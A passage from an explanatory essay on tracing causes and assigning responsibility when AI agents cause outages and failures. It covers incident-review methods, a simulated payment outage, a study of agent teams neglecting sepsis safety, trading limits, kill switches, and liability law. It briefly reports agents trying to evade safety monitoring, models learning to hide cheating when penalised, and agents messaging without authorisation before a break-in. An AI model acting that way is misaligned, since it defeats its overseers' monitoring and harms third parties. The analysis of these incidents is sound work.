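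*What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis* reports critics' objection that the method encourages a search for one cause at the start of a simple chain. The remedies can be weak too. According to *It's time to step it up*, Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 hospital analyses and found that most solutions involved training, process changes or reminders of existing policy. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a new instruction to be careful with restarts.

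Investigators using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, examine why the controls that should have prevented an accident did not. For each person or organisation involved, they identify the safety responsibilities, unsafe actions, mistaken beliefs, and circumstances that made those actions seem sensible.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after its pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway. That runway was too short, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. A traditional account could stop at pilot error, since the pilots did not check their compass heading against the runway.

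A CAST analysis also covers causes outside the cockpit. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the pilots' chart was out of date. The airport had faxed the airline a notice, but the airline left it out of the flight papers. One tired controller was handling both tower and radar work, although verbal guidance called for two people. Managers had ignored requests for more staff. The controller cleared the flight for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway.

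In the shop's outage, the same questions would lead reviewers to the missing link between the agents. The agent that restarted the service was relying on the old retry limit, and nobody had arranged for it to be told about changes. But CAST does not estimate how much each factor mattered. According to the MIT notes, investigators can almost always find operator error, flawed management and design faults, so finding them does not show that they made a difference in this outage. Reviewers can use CAST to decide which factors to test, then test them with replays or simulations.

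Blameless review is mainly a rule about how to treat people. Google's *Postmortem Culture* asks reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* describes a similar practice at the online marketplace, where engineers explain what they did, saw and expected without fear of punishment. An engineer who feared punishment would leave out the details that others need to prevent a repeat.

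Reviewers should not extend the assumption of good intentions to AI agents. In OpenAI's two monitoring incidents, the question was whether the agents were trying to evade oversight. But the concern about losing information also applies to training. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. Developers who respond to an incident by penalising what an agent wrote may lose evidence for the next review.

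Kitchen Soap argues that engineers remain accountable even when a review blames "the system," because they must explain their actions in detail and help to fix the problem. This is a reply to the familiar objection that such a review leaves nobody to answer for the failure. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* adds that a careful review can reveal bad judgement. Someone who bypassed three separate warnings probably acted carelessly, but if every example in the manual included the setting that bypassed those warnings, the manual needs fixing.

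This is a good reply for individual employees, but a weaker one for companies, which can write their own reviews and leave out embarrassing findings. Companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A system-level review can still hold a company to account if it names the duties the company failed to meet, as the Comair analysis does for the airline, the airport and the regulator. A separate body can then decide on penalties if it has access to the evidence.

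There is little proof that any of these methods prevents repeat failures. Google credits its reviews with reducing outages but gives no comparison with teams that did not use them, and the results of root-cause analysis in hospitals are inconclusive.

### Two findings on the same outage

Suppose the shop's first report contains this finding:

> The root cause was the operations agent's decision to restart the payment service at 7:52 p.m., which took the shop offline until midnight. Replays confirmed this, with an outage in 60% of runs. The agent should have foreseen the risk on such a busy evening. We have withdrawn its permission to restart services.

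The restart lasted a minute, so it does not by itself explain a four-hour outage. The 60% figure is reported without the number of runs or a comparison with evenings without a restart. The judgment that the agent "should have foreseen" the outcome relies on the outcome itself, since the finding leaves out what the agent could have known. The remedy leaves the new retry limit in place, so a brief network fault could cause the same outage. It would also make the agent wait whenever memory ran short, which was the worse choice on average.

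A second team, with a simulator and better records, might write:

> The shop could not take payments from 7:52 p.m. to midnight. An agent triggered the outage with a one-minute restart, and repeated requests sustained it. Another agent had raised the retry limit at 7:40. We simulated 400 busy evenings in each of four settings. There were 240 outages with both actions, 24 without the restart, 20 without the retry change and 8 with neither. If the simulator is accurate, there is at least an 85% chance that this outage would not have happened without the restart, and at least an 87% chance that it would not have happened without the retry change. Most of the risk came from the combination, and we have not divided that risk between the two actions. Restarting was a reasonable choice given the first agent's inputs, which did not include the new retry limit. We could not establish whether that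 agent had permission to look up the limit, or whether extra retries had helped to fill the service's memory before the restart. We recommend limiting retries when the service is overloaded and telling each agent about the other's changes. This finding does not establish who was responsible.

The two probabilities are the lower limits calculated earlier (90% and 92%), reduced to allow for chance variation in 400 runs. The team could also have reported Shapley values, as long as it explained that they depend on a chosen rule.

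The simulator is the weakest part of the second finding, but the engineers can check it against logs from past evenings. It predicts that 5% of restarts on busy evenings under the old retry limit will be followed by an outage. If the logs show 20 outages after 100 such restarts, the simulator is missing something important, and the team should withdraw the simulated percentages until they find out what it is.

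## What follows for the oversight of agents

The second finding on the shop's outage required a simulator, 1,600 simulated evenings and good records, and it did not settle who was responsible. People who oversee agents have to make decisions before they have such a finding, and after many incidents they will never get one. They can still compare policies over many cases, limit what each agent can do, interrupt feedback automatically, and decide in advance who is accountable for what.

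### Comparing policies over many cases

To learn which of two policies is safer, an operator needs an average effect, which is much easier to measure than the effect of one action in one incident. Engineers often start with a staged rollout, in which a new policy controls a small part of the system and then gradually more. They can also run a randomised holdout, in which a randomly chosen part keeps the old policy for comparison. A holdout works because chance decides which cases get the new policy, just as chance decided the changes to the thermostat's heating.

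Feedback can make a small rollout look safer than a full one. Suppose the shop's engineers had introduced the new retry limit gradually. When every attempt times out, a payment produces two attempts under the old limit and four under the new one. With 400 payments a second, and a share x of them under the new limit:

attempts per second = 400 × (2 + 2x)

The service can process 1,000 attempts a second, so it recovers from a restart as long as x is below 25%. A trial on 10% of payments would produce no outage. The engineers would get a warning only if they also measured recovery time. For a one-minute restart, the trial would raise it from about four minutes to about seven.

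Rare failures also need very large trials. If a policy handles 1,000 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. Both figures assume independent cases, but agents built on similar models often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula for equally correlated estimates, that implies a correlation ρ of about 0.68:

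10 / (1 + 9ρ) = 1.4

At that correlation, even a thousand such forecasters would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. A company that has several similar agents check another agent's work may get little more than one independent opinion.

### Safety in teams of agents

A model that acts safely alone may not do so in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine agents based on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

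One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost too much:

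(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

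The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from a team's good result on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable design combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager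 wrote before dividing the work.

An AI model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. This table shows how many percentage points each design gained over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, before and after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours:

| Design | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
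|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The gain from the document hardly changes, so the document probably works by making the agents more cautious.

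The gains are stronger evidence than the adjustment, because the researchers controlled the team designs but not the three behaviours. A more careful plan, for example, could lead to both more testing and a better program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

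In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's score. But all the models came from Anthropic, and the agents in each team shared a goal. The results may not carry over to agents that belong to competing firms.

### Limiting exposure

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from a bad action, whatever the reason for the action. Trading firms have long worked under such limits. EU and British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to cap the size and value of their orders and the number of messages they send, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In the United States, brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

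In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The following year, the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to work out how any single order had affected prices.

Limits on each agent's holdings do not necessarily limit the agents' combined holdings. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, each agent held 300 shares, but 400 agents together held 120,000, as many as the large seller sold in the smaller of the two tests. Wang and Saxena also found that none of the academic trading-agent designs they rated included the controls that market rules require.

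Feedback can also loosen a limit, as it did when rising trading volume let the Flash Crash program sell faster. A fixed cap on contracts per minute would not have risen with the volume.

The shop could use a retry budget. If it capped resends at 10% of new payments, the service would receive at most 440 attempts a second and would clear the backlog from a one-minute restart in under a minute. The same budget would help after a network fault. However, some payments would fail when one more attempt would have succeeded. Limits can also stop an agent from doing enough in an emergency, which may be when operators need it most.

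Permission limits, which restrict the systems an agent can change, are more reliable when software enforces them than when they are only instructions. OpenAI's agents reinterpreted their instructions about safety monitoring, but they could not have turned off alerts or removed a monitor without access to those controls.

### Stopping feedback

A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. A kill switch lets a person or program shut down an agent or a group of agents. Both can end a sustaining loop before anyone has identified the trigger, but neither always helps. For example, the simulated trading pause reduced only the larger crash.

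Traders may rush to sell before a trading pause begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and it ended trading early that day and again three days later. The regulator then suspended it, saying it had drawn prices towards the threshold for a halt.

Shutting down a system can also do harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among experts from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are not Bank policy. Some worried that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system. Members also noted that agents may act too fast for the usual procedures for deciding when to use a kill switch. They thought firms might need circuit breakers with preset conditions for some higher-risk uses.

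The Iberian blackout shows how stopping rules can interact. The protective equipment at each power plant worked like a kill switch, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Something similar could happen in a market if every fund shut down its buying agents after prices fell 5%, because the shutdowns would remove the buyers. Operators therefore need to test stopping rules together as well as one at a time.

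### The Bank of England on trading agents

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human to check every action was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden suggested studying whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Breeden announced no new rules, but Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

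The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that trading firms use more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The Bank also asks whether regulators have the information and tools to detect and contain the collective behaviour of many agents. In the November edition, it adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The committee's concerns include harm that could arise even when every agent works as intended, which a search for a faulty action would miss.

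One such harm is herding, in which many traders make the same choice at the same time and so amplify a price move. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026), Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England was using simulations to study when AI agents might herd. The Bank for International Settlements describes this work, a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, in *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers plan to compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that strengthen or weaken the correlation between decisions.

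The evidence so far is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes another simulated market in which agents with similar prompts behaved alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that prices stayed closer to an asset's true value when language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Correlated trading therefore need not destabilise a market. But those agents could tell how far the price was from the true value, which real traders can only estimate.

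*AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. Supervisors would need such records to recognise herding before they could decide which firms' agents had contributed to it.

### Power grids and control rooms

Grid operators can measure collective behaviour more directly, but the blackout inquiry found gaps in their records too. Besides the changes to voltage control and protective equipment, ENTSO-E recommends better monitoring of the whole system and closer coordination and data exchange between companies. It says operators could make these improvements with existing technology, and that market rules should stay in line with the physical limits of the grid. None of these changes requires knowing which plant disconnected first.

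The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. Providers must design such systems so that people can override or stop them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

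In North America, reliability standards that predate AI agents require certified human operators in the main real-time control posts. These rules make clear who is in charge, but an operator who has approved a long series of good recommendations may approve a bad one out of habit. Approval also does not cover alarms that a system has filtered out, as in Shenzhen.

### Assigning responsibility by role

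An organisation can decide in advance who answers for a system. Under Britain's senior managers regime, financial firms name a manager for each important area. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators have to prove the breach and the manager's failure, but not that a particular trade caused a loss.

The Financial Conduct Authority plans to apply this regime to AI agents, its chief data officer said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, had already warned that heads of trading would be responsible if AI trading went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*. In the shop, an engineer would similarly answer for the whole payment service, including every agent that can change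 it. That engineer would have a reason to check whether each agent had information about the others' changes. An AI agent serving as safety lead can improve a team's work, but a person or company still has to answer for the result.

Role-based responsibility is fair only if the person has enough information and authority to prevent the failure. It works less well for harm that arises between firms. The FCA's *The Mills Review* notes that, as firms delegate more to AI, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system. Every manager could take reasonable steps, and all the agents in a market could still sell at once. Even for single transactions, Business Quarter reports unresolved questions about liability and compensation, and says that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

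### How the law handles uncertain causation

Laws deal with uncertain causes partly by requiring less proof. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image, and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that include these reporting duties.

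The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who claim compensation do not have to prove that the company was careless, but they normally have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
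- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The company can rebut either presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party, such as another firm running its own agent, also contributed to the harm. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to their property or the loss of personal data, so the shop could not use the directive to recover its lost sales. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have added a presumption of causation to claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

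Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. These deadlines are far too short for a full causal investigation; the final report on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months.

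California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because this claim concerns the company's safeguards, the state may not have to show which agent's message led to the attack. Where American courts require foreseeability, they generally consider whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

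The investigations support both sides. The agents quickly resumed messaging after OpenAI erased an earlier board, and probing increased during training. Both facts favour the state if OpenAI knew about them before the attack. But OpenAI could argue that unauthorised messages between agents did not make an attack on another company foreseeable. No court has yet tested the allegation.

### Does weak attribution weaken deterrence?

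If nobody can trace a harm to an action, companies may have less reason to prevent it. This is a strong objection to any rule that relies only on the but-for test. For example, if four firms' agents each send enough traffic to crash a shared service, the service would still crash if any one of them sent none. No agent is then a but-for cause, so every firm could escape liability.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The legal scholar Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that this also discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity, because they pay for the accidents that care does not prevent. But a claimant usually still has to prove causation. Courts have sometimes relaxed that requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against several manufacturers of a drug that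 had harmed the daughters of women who took it, even though the claimant could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its share of the market.

Dividing the cost can weaken deterrence, however. Suppose the four firms' agents have a 1% chance each year of jointly causing a $10 million failure, and one firm could reduce that chance to 0.8% by spending $10,000 a year. The expected saving is:

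0.002 × $10,000,000 = $20,000

The precaution is worth its cost to the group. But if the firms divide any loss equally, the firm that pays for the precaution saves only $5,000 and has no financial reason to take it. The economist Bengt Holmström proved more generally in 1982 that when only a team's joint result is observable, no rule that divides exactly that result among the members can give all of them the right incentives.

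A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring the precaution and fining firms that do not take it. If inspectors catch one in five violations each year, a fine above $50,000 makes compliance cheaper than violation:

0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000

A fine for skipping required precautions applies whether or not a failure occurs, so nobody has to trace a failure to a firm. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and firms may do no more than the rules require. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually knows more than the regulator about its own agents.

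Strict liability is most useful when one company controls the system and the causal link is clear, as in the Replit incident. Duties attached to roles are more useful in markets and power grids, where many firms' agents interact. Difficulty tracing an outcome to a single action is a good reason to change what companies are liable for, but not to blame one action anyway.

Both approaches need good records, but a company might hope to escape liability by keeping poor ones or withholding them. The Product Liability Directive reduces that incentive. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
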